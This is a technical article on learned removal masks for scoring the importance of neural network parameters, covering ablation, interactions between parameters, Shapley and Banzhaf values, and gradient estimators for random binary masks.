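# Scoring a Neural Network's Parameters with Learned Removal Masks

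## Removing parameters to see which ones a network needs

Researchers use a learned removal mask to find which of a trained neural network's parameters matter for what the network does. The mask builds on a crude test, in which they delete part of the network, run it again and measure how much worse it performs. It extends this test to very many parameters at once, because testing them one by one would be slow and often misleading. The test dates from 1980s work on making networks smaller, but much of the current interest comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow.

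A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them are weights, each of which multiplies a signal passing from one unit (or neuron) to the next. Most of the rest are biases, constants that a unit adds to its input. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are over a set of examples. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its usual loss is cross-entropy. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over a text. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of that average. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

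Removing, or ablating, a parameter means replacing it with a value that contains no learned information, usually zero, while leaving the other parameters unchanged. A mask is a list with one entry per parameter, 1 to keep it and 0 to remove it. Multiplying the parameters by the mask, entry by entry, gives the ablated network. For example, applying the mask 1, 0, 1 to the parameters 0.8, −1.2 and 0.3 gives 0.8, 0 and 0.3.

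### The damage from a single removal

For parameter number i, the damage is

damage(i) = L(without i) − L(intact)

where L is the loss and both runs use the same examples. Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, defined this quantity for whole units and called it relevance. They explained why a glance at a unit's outgoing weights won't do instead. Large weights can cancel each other, or feed units so close to saturation that extra input hardly moves them, or feed units that themselves have little influence further on. Removal takes care of all this, because the rest of the network runs exactly as it normally would.

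Their smallest demonstration used a network with four inputs. The first input predicted the correct output perfectly, and the other three had correlations of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with that output. After training, the relevance scores were 5.36 for the first input and close to zero for the rest. The connection strengths roughly followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, which would suggest that the second input matters a fair amount.

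A weight's size is also a poor guide to its importance in large language models. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one weight among Llama-7B's roughly seven billion parameters whose removal raised perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles from 5.67 to 1,211. When they kept that weight and removed 7,000 of the other largest weights, including some larger than it, perplexity rose only to 6.08. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in Mistral-7B, where zeroing one weight cut accuracy on four-option science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about chance. They then zeroed two of the largest weights in each of five other models and saw no measurable change. Those models may still have a critical weight, since a search by size could easily have missed it.

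Removing a single weight usually changes a network's loss very little. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, zeroed weights one at a time in four small language models. The resulting changes in cross-entropy ranged from above 10⁻³ to below 10⁻⁶, where numerical noise obscures the effect. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, point out that training on small random batches leaves some neurons whose removal lowers the loss.

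### Cost and joint effects

Scoring every parameter this way takes one evaluation of the network per parameter, plus one for the intact network. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989) thought this far too laborious for a digit-reading network with 2,578 parameters. Networks have since grown faster than computers have improved. At one evaluation per second, scoring a seven-billion-parameter model would take about 220 years.

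The other problem, which more computing power would not fix, is that the damage from removing several parameters together can differ from the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1, and its output is a + b capped at 1, which is the correct answer. Removing either weight leaves the output at 1, so scoring them one at a time would label both useless, even though removing both lowers the output to 0. Individual scores can also overstate the damage. If the output is a × b, removing either weight lowers it from 1 to 0, so each weight scores 1, but removing both also lowers the output by only 1. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) make the same criticism of leaving out one input feature at a time in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, noting that it can understate a feature's contribution because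 of saturation.

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case in real models. They picked four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and silenced every combination of them.

| Neurons silenced | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | about 1,586,000 |

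Silencing the four neurons one at a time raises the loss by amounts that sum to roughly 0.09, while silencing them all together raises it by about 11.4. Qin and colleagues chose these neurons with a search that kept silencing neurons until perplexity had risen at least tenfold, so they are not a random sample, and a large increase at some point was guaranteed. The search did not guarantee that the first three steps would appear to do so little damage.

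Adding up weights' separate scores sometimes predicts the effect of deleting them together. Le Cun and colleagues deleted weights from their digit-recognition network, least important first, using scores estimated from the curvature of the loss. The sum of the scores predicted the actual loss well for about the first 800 deletions, some 30% of the network. After that the prediction fell short, partly because it left out interactions between weights, which had grown too large to ignore.

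Testing every subset of a network's parameters would give a complete answer, but n parameters have 2ⁿ subsets, or about 10⁷⁷⁶ for the 1989 digit reader. Even the subsets of exactly ten weights number more than 10²⁷. Molchanov and colleagues searched exhaustively, but only over the 65,536 subsets of the 16 filters in the first layer of a small image network (a filter is the group of weights that computes one output channel).

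For small numbers of removals, the exhaustive search was not significantly better than a greedy search, which removes the least harmful filter, measures all the remaining ones again, and repeats. This makes greedy search a reasonable choice for shrinking a network, because re-measuring accounts for backups. Once one of two duplicate weights is gone, the measured damage from removing the other rises to its full value. Greedy search is much less useful for finding the set whose removal does the *most* harm, because removing either duplicate alone does no damage at first, so the search has no basis for picking either.

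Learning a mask avoids having to test every possible mask. Each parameter gets an adjustable probability of removal, and the trained weights stay fixed. An optimiser tunes all the probabilities together while random draws of the mask remove many parameters at a time. Some draws will remove two duplicate weights together, and the loss then reflects their joint effect. The optimiser is not guaranteed to find the best mask.

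### From fixed gates to learned masks

Mozer and Smolensky used an early form of mask, multiplying each unit's output by a coefficient, where 1 left the unit unchanged and 0 deleted it. They kept the coefficients fixed and used them only to estimate each unit's relevance with little computation, from the derivative of the error. They noted that the same procedure would work with one coefficient per connection, and that Yann LeCun had independently developed something similar. LeCun's work led to *Optimal Brain Damage*, which defined deletion as setting a weight to zero and freezing it there. *Optimal Brain Damage* also called the joint problem of finding the set of weights whose deletion raises the error least "practically insoluble in the general case".

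Le Cun and colleagues mainly wanted smaller networks that generalised better. Mozer and Smolensky wanted that too, but they also hoped to find simple rules in the trimmed network. They would accept a network that got 95% of cases right if it was easier to understand than a perfect one.

Interpretability researchers later began training the masks themselves, starting with masks over inputs. De Cao and colleagues trained small classifiers to drop as many words as possible from a language model's input while keeping its output nearly the same, then adapted the method to the model's intermediate states. In 2021, Csordás and colleagues and Cao and colleagues each learned masks over the weights of trained networks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes both as part of a line of work on weight masking that began with *Skeletonization*.

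### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of parameters is necessary for a function if removing only that set breaks the function. It is sufficient if it performs the function with everything else removed. People often call both properties "importance", but a set can have either one without the other. For example, a alone is sufficient but not necessary in the capped-sum network, and necessary but not sufficient in the product network.

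The distinction determines which parameters a mask selects. An optimiser that minimises the number of parameters whose removal breaks the capped-sum network has to select both weights. If it instead minimises the number needed to keep the network working, it will select one weight arbitrarily and discard the other. Both answers are correct, but someone who saw only the second mask might conclude that the discarded weight does nothing.

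Necessity tests usually disturb a small part of the network, while a sufficiency test may delete nearly all of it, so that the surviving weights receive signals unlike any they received in training. However, necessity tests can find parameters that are not specific to the task being tested. The critical weight in Llama-7B is necessary for answering science questions and for almost anything else the model does with text, so finding it reveals very little about how the model answers science questions.

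Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for the parts of a network's parameters that are both necessary and sufficient for computing its output on a given input. They assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise there would be no separable parts to find.

### What to put in place of the removed part

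Zero is the obvious replacement for a weight, because a connection of strength zero is the same as no connection. The choice is less obvious for an activation, the value that a neuron or larger component outputs on a particular input. Suppose a neuron outputs about 5 whatever the input. Zero ablation sets its output to 0, which the later layers may never have received before, so the loss could jump even though the neuron carries almost no information. Mean ablation sets the output to its average over a set of inputs, here about 5, so the loss would barely change. Mozer and Smolensky had noticed that a bias in the next layer could replace a unit with near-constant activity.

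Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two sources of damage from ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of what the component conveyed about the input. Spoofing is the harm done when the replacement value conveys something false or inconsistent with the rest of the network's signals. Only deletion is much evidence of importance, and optimal ablation tries to isolate it by substituting the constant that does the least harm. Resample ablation instead inserts the component's value from a different, randomly chosen input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of circuits (subnetworks proposed to explain how a model does one task), uses zero ablation to measure necessity, but acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with means.

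Zeroing weights also causes this problem to some extent. If a neuron always outputs about 5, a weight of 2 adds about 10 to the next unit's input, and zeroing the weight removes that constant along with any information the neuron passes on. A weight has the same value on every input, so replacing it with its average would change nothing. To get the equivalent of mean ablation, an experimenter has to add the missing 10 back as a bias.

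### Which parts to mask

A mask can have one entry per weight or one per group of weights, such as a row or column of a weight matrix. In the usual layout, each row holds the weights that feed one output, and each column holds the weights that leave one input. Zeroing a neuron's output has the same effect as zeroing the column of weights that multiply it in the next matrix. Masking groups instead of individual weights makes the search far smaller. For example, one matrix in the language model OLMo-1B has 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, so a mask over its rows has 2,048 entries, while a mask over its weights has nearly 17 million.

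Coarse units can lump different jobs together. In a model of Python code, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied a neuron that responds mostly to numbers. Their automated pipeline wrote a separate description for each of the neuron's nine nonzero input weights, and several were tied to numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits. A score for the whole neuron would have hidden these differences. Mechanisms can also be spread across several components. Braun and colleagues argue for working with parameters partly because a set of parameters can span neurons, attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text) and layers.

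Bushnaq and colleagues add a practical reason. Many interpretability methods explain a network by fitting simpler functions to its activations, which makes it hard to relate the explanation to the parameters that do the computing. Someone who wants to change one behaviour precisely has to know which parameters to edit. As a proof of concept, the researchers altered by hand how a small language model predicts emotions.

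These results don't establish that single weights are the right unit of analysis in ordinary models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted a weight as interpretable if a short description of when it matters held up on new text. In two models whose training had forced 98% to 99% of weights to zero, 15% and 9.6% of the remaining weights passed this test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% of weights in two ordinary dense models. Bushnaq and colleagues and Braun and colleagues use learned components that each combine many weights, rather than single weights. In a dense network, a damage score can identify a weight that matters without showing what it does. To learn that, it is probably better to study the weights it works with.

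## The objective over random masks and what its optimum means

A random mask gives each weight i a switch r_i, which is 1 if the weight is removed and 0 if it is kept. Each switch is independently 1 with probability q_i, written r_i ~ Bernoulli(q_i). If θ is the list of trained weights and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, each draw of the mask produces a network with weights θ ⊙ (1 − r). To learn the mask, training adjusts the removal probabilities q and keeps θ fixed.

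The removal objective looks for a small set of weights whose removal does a lot of damage:

maximise E[L(θ ⊙ (1 − r))] − λ Σ q_i

The keeping objective looks for a small set that works without the rest:

minimise E[L(θ ⊙ (1 − r))] + λ Σ (1 − q_i)

E[…] is the average over random draws of the mask, so the first term in both lines is the expected loss of the damaged network. Σ q_i is the average number of weights that a draw removes, and Σ (1 − q_i) is the average number it keeps. The constant λ is the penalty per weight, in units of loss. At λ = 0.01, removing one more weight improves the removal objective only if it raises the expected loss by more than 0.01. The λ term is called an L0 penalty, after the L0 norm, which counts the nonzero entries in a list whatever their size.

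In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) applied the same two objectives, which they called the deletion game and the preservation game, to regions of an image. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) applied the keeping objective to weights, but they wanted smaller networks and trained the weights together with the mask, so the mask describes a new network. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze the weights before learning the masks, so their masks pick out parts of the network that training had already produced.

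With the same loss and the same λ, the two objectives differ only by a constant. Σ (1 − q_i) equals n − Σ q_i, where n is the number of weights, so the keeping objective is the removal objective plus λn. Removal training maximizes this shared function, while keeping training minimizes it, so the two masks needn't resemble each other, and you can't get one from the other by swapping zeros and ones.

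Either one can be smaller. On images, *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that the deletion game usually gave sparser explanations, because destroying the evidence for an object takes fewer pixels than preserving it. Backups make destroying take more than preserving, as in the capped-sum network described earlier.

### Why maximising a loss causes trouble

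Cross-entropy can't fall below zero, so minimising it is safe, but it grows without limit as the probability of the correct token approaches zero. The removal objective counts all of that growth as damage.

Suppose the intact model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in each of ten examples. A mask that lowers all ten to 0.1 raises the average loss by 1.61. A mask that leaves nine unchanged and lowers the tenth to one in a hundred million raises it by 1.77. The second mask therefore scores higher on the removal objective, even though it harms the model's predictions on only one example.

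The loss can also rise well above that of a model that spreads its probability evenly over its vocabulary. Such a model has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size, about 128,000 for Llama-3.2-1B. Silencing the four neurons that Qin and colleagues found in that model raised perplexity to about 1.6 million, so the damaged model was confidently wrong. Its loss was about 2.5 higher than with even guessing. That difference is large compared with the damage from removing most single weights, and it's doubtful that it reflects what the neurons did. The wide range of losses also makes λ hard to set, because a penalty that suits the first few units of damage is negligible beside the later ones. The objective does have a maximum, since a network has only finitely many masks, but the mask that reaches it may be one that nobody would want.

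Unbounded measures cause a similar problem in evaluation. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for learning to rank components by importance, criticises a benchmark that measures the gap between a model's scores for two answers. The benchmark averages this gap across circuit sizes, and because the gap has no ceiling, a huge value at one size can hide poor values at others.

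The usual remedy is to give the optimiser a target it can reach. Fong and Vedaldi minimised the classifier's probability for the target class, which cannot fall below zero. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, push the masked model's output towards a uniform distribution.

A bounded target still allows misleading masks. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's images, the mask that stopped the network from recognising a pole left the pole unchanged and added sharp, unnatural patterns to the sky. To prevent this, they shifted the mask at random during training and required it to be smooth. Smoothness has no obvious equivalent for a weight mask, because weights have no natural layout in which neighbouring entries should agree. However, binary masks leave less room for such patterns than the fractional masks used on images.

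### The slope for each weight

To see what training does, fix every probability except q_i. A draw removes weight i with probability q_i and keeps it otherwise, so the expected loss splits into two cases:

E[L] = q_i · E[L | i removed] + (1 − q_i) · E[L | i present]

The switches are independent, so neither of the averages on the right depends on q_i. As q_i changes, the expected loss follows a straight line with slope

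∂E[L]/∂q_i = E[L | i removed] − E[L | i present]

This is the damage from removing weight i, averaged over random states of the rest of the network. Bian, Rong and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Learning for Cooperative Games*, obtain the same identity by writing out the sum over all subsets. The penalty subtracts λ from the slope in both objectives. Training on the removal objective therefore raises q_i when the averaged damage is above λ and lowers it when the damage is below. Training on the keeping objective does the opposite. (Measuring the slope exactly would take far too many draws, so in practice the optimiser works with estimates.)

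The objective is linear in each probability when the others are held fixed, so q_1 can be moved to either 0 or 1 without making the objective worse. Repeating this for q_2 and each remaining probability turns any set of probabilities into a definite mask that is at least as good. Some optimum is therefore always a definite mask, although probabilities between 0 and 1 can tie with it.

Yin, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Best Subset Selection via Gradient-Based Optimization*, proved the corresponding result for choosing variables in a linear regression. Their method refits the regression for each mask, whereas a removal mask acts on frozen weights, but the same argument applies. In both cases, randomness doesn't improve the optimum, but it lets the search follow a gradient because the mask probabilities can vary continuously between zero and one.

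The search is still hard. The regression problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast method that works in every case, and restating it with probabilities doesn't change that. The expected loss is linear in each q_i separately, but it curves when several change together because the slope for one weight depends on the probabilities of the others. It can also have many separate peaks.

Removing a weight half the time also differs from halving it. In the capped-sum network, where a and b are both 1, halving them leaves the output at 1, so half of each weight looks spare. Removing each with probability 0.5 zeroes both in a quarter of draws, and the expected output drops to 0.75. Csordás and colleagues kept their mask entries at exactly 0 or 1 in every draw for a related reason. Fractional entries would let training rescale the weights and so change the function the network computes.

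### Single removal, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value

The average damage from removing one weight depends on how much of the rest of the network is missing. If every other weight's removal probability is 0, the rest is intact and the slope is the damage from removing that weight alone. Two other choices of these probabilities lead to quantities from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payoff among players who work together. Here the players are the weights, a coalition is a set of removed weights, and its payoff is the damage from removing them.

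If every other probability is 1/2, all 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the other weights are equally likely, so the slope is the plain average of weight i's extra damage over those combinations. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value, a generalisation of an index of voting power.

The Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, comes from letting the players join in a random order and crediting each with what it adds on arrival. To connect it with the slope, give each weight a random removal time between 0 and 1. When weight i's turn comes at time t, each of the others has already gone with probability t, so the expected extra damage is the slope with all the other probabilities set to t. Averaging over t gives

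Shapley(i) = ∫₀¹ ∂E[L]/∂q_i (t, …, t) dt

The integral runs along the diagonal of the cube of possible probabilities, from the corner where every parameter is present to the corner where every parameter is removed.

Both connections come from Guillermo Owen. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended a game from the corners of this cube to its interior with a function that is linear in each variable. For a removal mask, that function is the expected loss. Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, showed that differentiating this function at the cube's midpoint gives the Banzhaf value. The diagonal formula is still used to estimate Shapley values. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, evaluate the slope at 11 or 21 evenly spaced values of t, depending on the number of input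 features. They compute the slopes at the two ends exactly, because each end needs only one difference per feature, and estimate the rest by sampling coalitions.

These numbers are far apart for the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Based on the perplexities that Qin and colleagues measured, with the rest of the model intact, the average damage from removing one neuron is about 0.02 when the other three are all present. It rises to about 0.05 if each of the others has a 0.1 chance of removal, and to about 1.5 if that chance is 1/2, which gives the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value is about 2.8. These values differ only because they assume different states for the other three neurons.

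*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares many methods for explaining models by deleting inputs, argues that the Shapley value gives the most complete explanation. One reason is that Shapley values add up to the total payoff, which here is the damage from removing everything. This advantage is less clear for a network's weights, because half of the diagonal that the Shapley value averages over covers networks that have lost more than half of their weights. If a network stops working once a random 5% of its weights are gone, 95% of the average describes a weight's effect in a network that has already stopped working.

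Learning a mask uses the slopes at the current probabilities, which change during training, so it doesn't compute either value. Early on, these slopes describe a network with a few random gaps, but near the end they describe the damage from changing one weight in the final mask. *Explaining by Removing* gives the penalised problem a game-theoretic reading in which every player receives the same amount λ, and a coalition's excess is its payoff minus the total its members receive. The best removal mask is the coalition with the largest excess.

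### A network with three weights

Suppose a network has weights a, b and c, and removing them does

damage = r_a·r_b + 0.5·r_c

Here a and b back each other up, and c works alone. With λ = 0.2, the possible masks compare as follows.

| Weights removed | Damage | Damage minus 0.2 per removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| a or b | 0 | −0.2 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| a and b | 1 | 0.6 |
| c and one of a, b | 0.5 | 0.1 |
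| All three | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Removing one weight at a time gives a, b and c scores of 0, 0 and 0.5, which misses the importance of a and b. The slope for a is q_b, since removing a does damage only in draws that also remove b. Averaging q_b from 0 to 1 gives a Shapley value of 0.5 for a, and b and c also get 0.5. These add up to 1.5, the damage from removing all three weights. The Banzhaf values are also 0.5 each, but the two differ in larger groups. If damage of 1 required removing three weights together, each would have a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4.

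Removing all three weights maximizes the removal objective. Removing only a or only b minimizes the keeping objective, so the best keeping mask keeps c and one of the pair. *Explaining by Removing* warns about both failures seen here: removing one item at a time can give near-zero scores to a group that matters collectively, and methods that select a subset may keep only one member of a group. It also describes a method that scores a set by how well the model performs with only that set and how badly it performs without it. If the two parts count equally and λ is the same, that method would select all three weights.

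The discussion so far covers only the best masks, which gradient training may not find. Suppose every removal probability starts at 0.1 and training follows the gradient of the removal objective upwards. The slope for c is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so q_c rises towards 1. The slopes for a and b are both 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so their probabilities fall, which makes the slopes more negative. Training ends with a mask that removes only c. Its value is 0.3, a third of the best available. No single change can improve it, because removing a or b alone adds a penalty of 0.2 and does no damage.

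At q = 0.1, random draws remove a and b together only once in a hundred draws, too rarely to offset the penalty. If both removal probabilities had started above 0.2, they would have risen and training would have found all three weights. Larger groups of backups are harder to find because, if k weights can each do the job alone, the averaged damage from removing any one of them is proportional to qᵏ⁻¹. At q = 0.1, this factor is 0.01 for three weights and 0.001 for four.

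Csordás and colleagues also started by keeping each weight with probability 0.9, but they used the keeping objective, and with that objective this start does no harm in this example. Descent raises the removal probabilities of a and b from 0.1 towards 0.2, where the objective's slope with respect to each is zero. This balance is unstable. Once noise in the draws pushes one probability slightly above 0.2, the other starts to fall, and they separate until one reaches 1 and the other 0. The noise, rather than anything in the network, determines which weight survives.

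Starting the removal objective at a higher probability is probably not an easy fix for a network with millions of weights. At q = 0.3, nearly a third of the network is missing from every draw, so the averaged damage may reflect how weights behave in a network that hardly works. At a very low q, the draws stay close to the real network, but joint removals are so rare that the slopes are almost the same as single-removal scores. Setting λ low at first and raising it later would help in the three-weight case, since any λ below 0.1 gives a and b positive slopes at the start.

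### Three numbers that people call a score

A weight's final removal probability is the most obvious candidate for its score, but it is mostly a yes-or-no answer because the best solutions lie at 0 and 1. Csordás and colleagues found that their values settled near the two ends, and they thresholded them at 0.5 to get a definite mask. If a weight is left at 0.3, probably training stopped early, the weight's averaged damage was close to λ, or a balance like the one between a and b had not yet tipped. The value doesn't mean that the weight is "30% important".

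Behind the probability there is usually a logit, φ_i = log(q_i / (1 − q_i)), which can take any value and so is easier to optimise. It looks more like a graded score. For the removal objective its slope is

q_i(1 − q_i) · (averaged damage − λ)

Yin and colleagues derive the same form for a single variable and note that a probability reaches 0 or 1 only as its logit goes to infinity. The logit of a clearly important weight therefore never converges, and its value depends on how long training ran. Differences between logits can still carry some information. Under plain gradient ascent with constant damage, if one weight's damage exceeds λ by ten times as much as another's, its logit ends up ahead by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. The Adam optimiser can lose this information too, because Arora and colleagues show that under some settings its updates depend little on the size of the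 gradient.

Bian and colleagues make the logit meaningful by adding the mask's entropy, multiplied by a temperature T, to the objective. This rewards randomness, so the best probabilities lie between 0 and 1, at the point where T times the logit equals the slope. With a penalty included, T times the logit is the averaged damage minus λ. In the three-weight example, setting T = 0.1 also gets training out of its trap. All three removal probabilities rise from 0.1 to nearly 1, and the scores are about 0.8 for a and b and 0.3 for c.

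Bian and colleagues used no penalty in their experiments, and the players were input features or training examples. Removing features in order of this score usually lowered a classifier's predicted probability faster than removing them in Banzhaf or Shapley order, though the orders were often similar. For one classifier of census data, the new score and the Banzhaf value ranked marital status third, and the Shapley value ranked it fourth. They say there is no standard for deciding which is right.

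The third kind of score is the largest λ at which the mask still selects a weight. This score is in units of loss and doesn't depend on how long a logit has been growing, but finding it takes a training run for each λ. In the three-weight example, it also depends on the objective and on whether training finds the best mask.

| Score | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-removal damage | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
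| Banzhaf or Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switching λ, best removal mask | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switching λ, removal mask trained from q = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Switching λ, best keeping mask | 1 (or 0) | 0 (or 1) | 0.5 |

The keeping mask gives one of the two backups the highest score in the table and the other the lowest. With one backup removed, removing the other would cause the full damage of 1, so the mask keeps it. Keeping both isn't worth the added penalty. If different runs keep different backups, neither has a stable score.

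Some weights don't have a single value of λ at which they switch between being removed and being kept. Suppose removing x alone does damage of 1, and removing y and z together does 1.8 in total, whether or not x is also removed. Removing only one of y and z adds no damage. The best removal mask then contains y and z when λ is below 0.8, only x when λ is between 0.8 and 1, and nothing when λ is above 1. Because x enters the mask and then leaves it as λ rises, the best masks at different values of λ are not all nested.

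## Computing gradients through random keep-or-remove choices

Backpropagation computes, in one backward pass, how much the loss would change if each number in a network changed slightly. It fails when a random switch determines whether a weight is kept. To draw the switch for a weight with keep probability 0.9, a computer picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and keeps the weight if u is below 0.9. If u is 0.35, raising the keep probability to 0.91 still keeps the weight, so the loss stays the same and the derivative is zero. The same is true for almost every u. The switch changes, jumping from 0 to 1, only if u falls between 0.9 and 0.91. The slope of the expected loss comes entirely from these rare jumps, which the derivative of a single draw does not include.

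Researchers usually write the remedies in terms of keeping. Let b_i = 1 − r_i be the keep switch, p_i = 1 − q_i the keep probability and l_i = −φ_i its logit. Then p_i = σ(l_i), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function. If f(b) is the loss under mask b, the slope to estimate is

∂E[f]/∂l_i = p_i(1 − p_i) · (E[f | i present] − E[f | i removed])

Yin and Zhou (2018) note in *ARM* that with a single switch, two evaluations of the loss give the gradient exactly. With n weights, the gradient for each weight requires averaging the loss over every combination of the other switches. One could instead fix a random draw of the other switches and evaluate the loss with weight i on and off, but repeating this for every weight takes as much computation as scoring weights one at a time. The penalty is easy to differentiate because the expected number of kept weights is Σ p_i.

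### Estimates from the loss alone

The oldest remedy is the score-function estimator, better known as REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. It draws one mask, runs the network and estimates the slope for every weight as

f(b) · (b_i − p_i)

The REINFORCE estimate is unbiased (its expected value equals the true slope) and needs no derivative of the network, but its variance is high. Suppose the loss is 2.0 with a weight present and 2.1 without it, and the keep probability is 0.9. The true slope is 0.09 × (2.0 − 2.1) = −0.009. REINFORCE gives 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.2 with probability 0.9 and 2.1 × (−0.9) = −1.89 with probability 0.1. These average to −0.009, but their standard deviation is 0.63, about 70 times the size of the slope. Reducing the standard error to the size of the slope would take nearly 5,000 draws.

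Most of that noise comes from the overall level of the loss, which has nothing to do with the weight. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, leaves the average unchanged because b_i − p_i averages zero. A baseline of 2.0 cuts the standard deviation to 0.027. Running a second, independent mask b′ and using each mask's loss as the other's baseline gives

½ · (f(b) − f(b′)) · (b_i − b′_i)

with a standard deviation of 0.019, at the cost of a second run.

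Yin and Zhou's ARM (augment-REINFORCE-merge) also runs two masks, but makes them deliberately opposed. It draws one uniform number u_i per weight. The first mask b keeps the weight if u_i < p_i, and the second mask b̃ keeps it if 1 − u_i < p_i. The estimate is

(f(b̃) − f(b)) · (u_i − ½)

ARM is also unbiased, and its standard deviation in the example is 0.018. Yin and Zhou prove that when the loss never changes sign, as with cross-entropy, ARM's pairing gives lower variance than averaging two independent draws of the unpaired estimator.

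The comparison looks less good for ARM when there are many weights. Dong, Mnih and Tucker (2020), in *DisARM*, point out that u_i adds randomness of its own, which the loss doesn't depend on. Take a weight with keep probability 0.99. The two masks treat it the same way 98% of the time, so any difference between their losses must come from other weights, yet ARM still moves this weight's logit by a random amount. Their estimator, DisARM, averages this noise away:

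½ · (f(b) − f(b̃)) · (b_i − b̃_i) · σ(|l_i|)

The DisARM estimate is zero whenever both masks keep the weight or both remove it. DisARM takes the same amount of computation as ARM and never has higher variance. Dong and colleagues also found that using the two independent masks described above worked as well as ARM or better. Yin, Ho and colleagues independently derived the same formula as DisARM for their regression problem.

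Li and Ji (2019), in *L0-ARM*, used ARM to learn masks while training small image networks. On a digit classifier with matched settings, ARM removed 95.5% of the weights and the hard concrete method of Louizos and colleagues (explained below) removed 91.1%, both with 99.1% accuracy. On a much larger image network, the hard concrete method removed nothing and ARM removed about half of the removable weights. However, that fraction was close to 50% on both datasets, and doubling the penalty changed it by less than 0.3 percentage points, so something other than the penalty may have determined it. Li and Ji also tried a version of ARM that needs only one run per step, but it was noisier and usually removed fewer weights.

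All these estimators are limited because each run of the network produces only one loss, from which they must estimate the slopes of millions of weights. Backpropagation computes a separate derivative for every weight in one pass. Some methods, such as REBAR and RELAX, use those derivatives to build a better baseline and remain unbiased, but they take more computation. Most work on weight masks uses the derivatives directly, which introduces some bias.

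### Softening the switch

To use derivatives, the mask has to change smoothly with the logit. In 2016, two groups published the same way of doing this: Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*. For a two-way choice, the method has the names Gumbel-sigmoid and binary concrete. It replaces the switch with

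s_i = σ((l_i + ε_i)/τ), where ε_i = log u_i − log(1 − u_i)

The random number u_i again lies between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature. All the randomness comes from ε_i, which doesn't depend on the logit l_i, so once ε_i is drawn, s_i is a smooth function of l_i with derivative s_i(1 − s_i)/τ. A low temperature moves s_i towards 0 or 1, and a high one moves it towards 0.5.

The gradient is biased because the network now runs with fractional weights. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) states that the gradient is unbiased for the softened loss but biased for the original. In the capped-sum network, soft values of 0.6 on both weights keep the output at its cap, so the derivatives are zero even though the network needs one of the two weights.

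Lowering the temperature reduces this bias but makes the gradients erratic. At τ = 0.01, the derivative of s_i can reach 25, but for a weight with keep probability 0.9 it is negligible in about 99% of draws. Jang and colleagues therefore started with a high temperature and lowered it during training. Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) did the same in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, lowering it from 2.0 to 0.3 over 100,000 steps while learning masks on a frozen image classifier.

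### Rounding in one direction only

The straight-through estimator runs the network with a rounded mask and computes the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. It sets b_i to 1 if s_i is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. That gives exact draws with keep probability σ(l_i) at any temperature, as Csordás and colleagues prove. In code, they write

b_i = stop(1[s_i > 0.5] − s_i) + s_i

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and stop(…) makes the software treat its contents as a constant. The two copies of s_i cancel in the value of b_i, but the derivative comes only from the last one.

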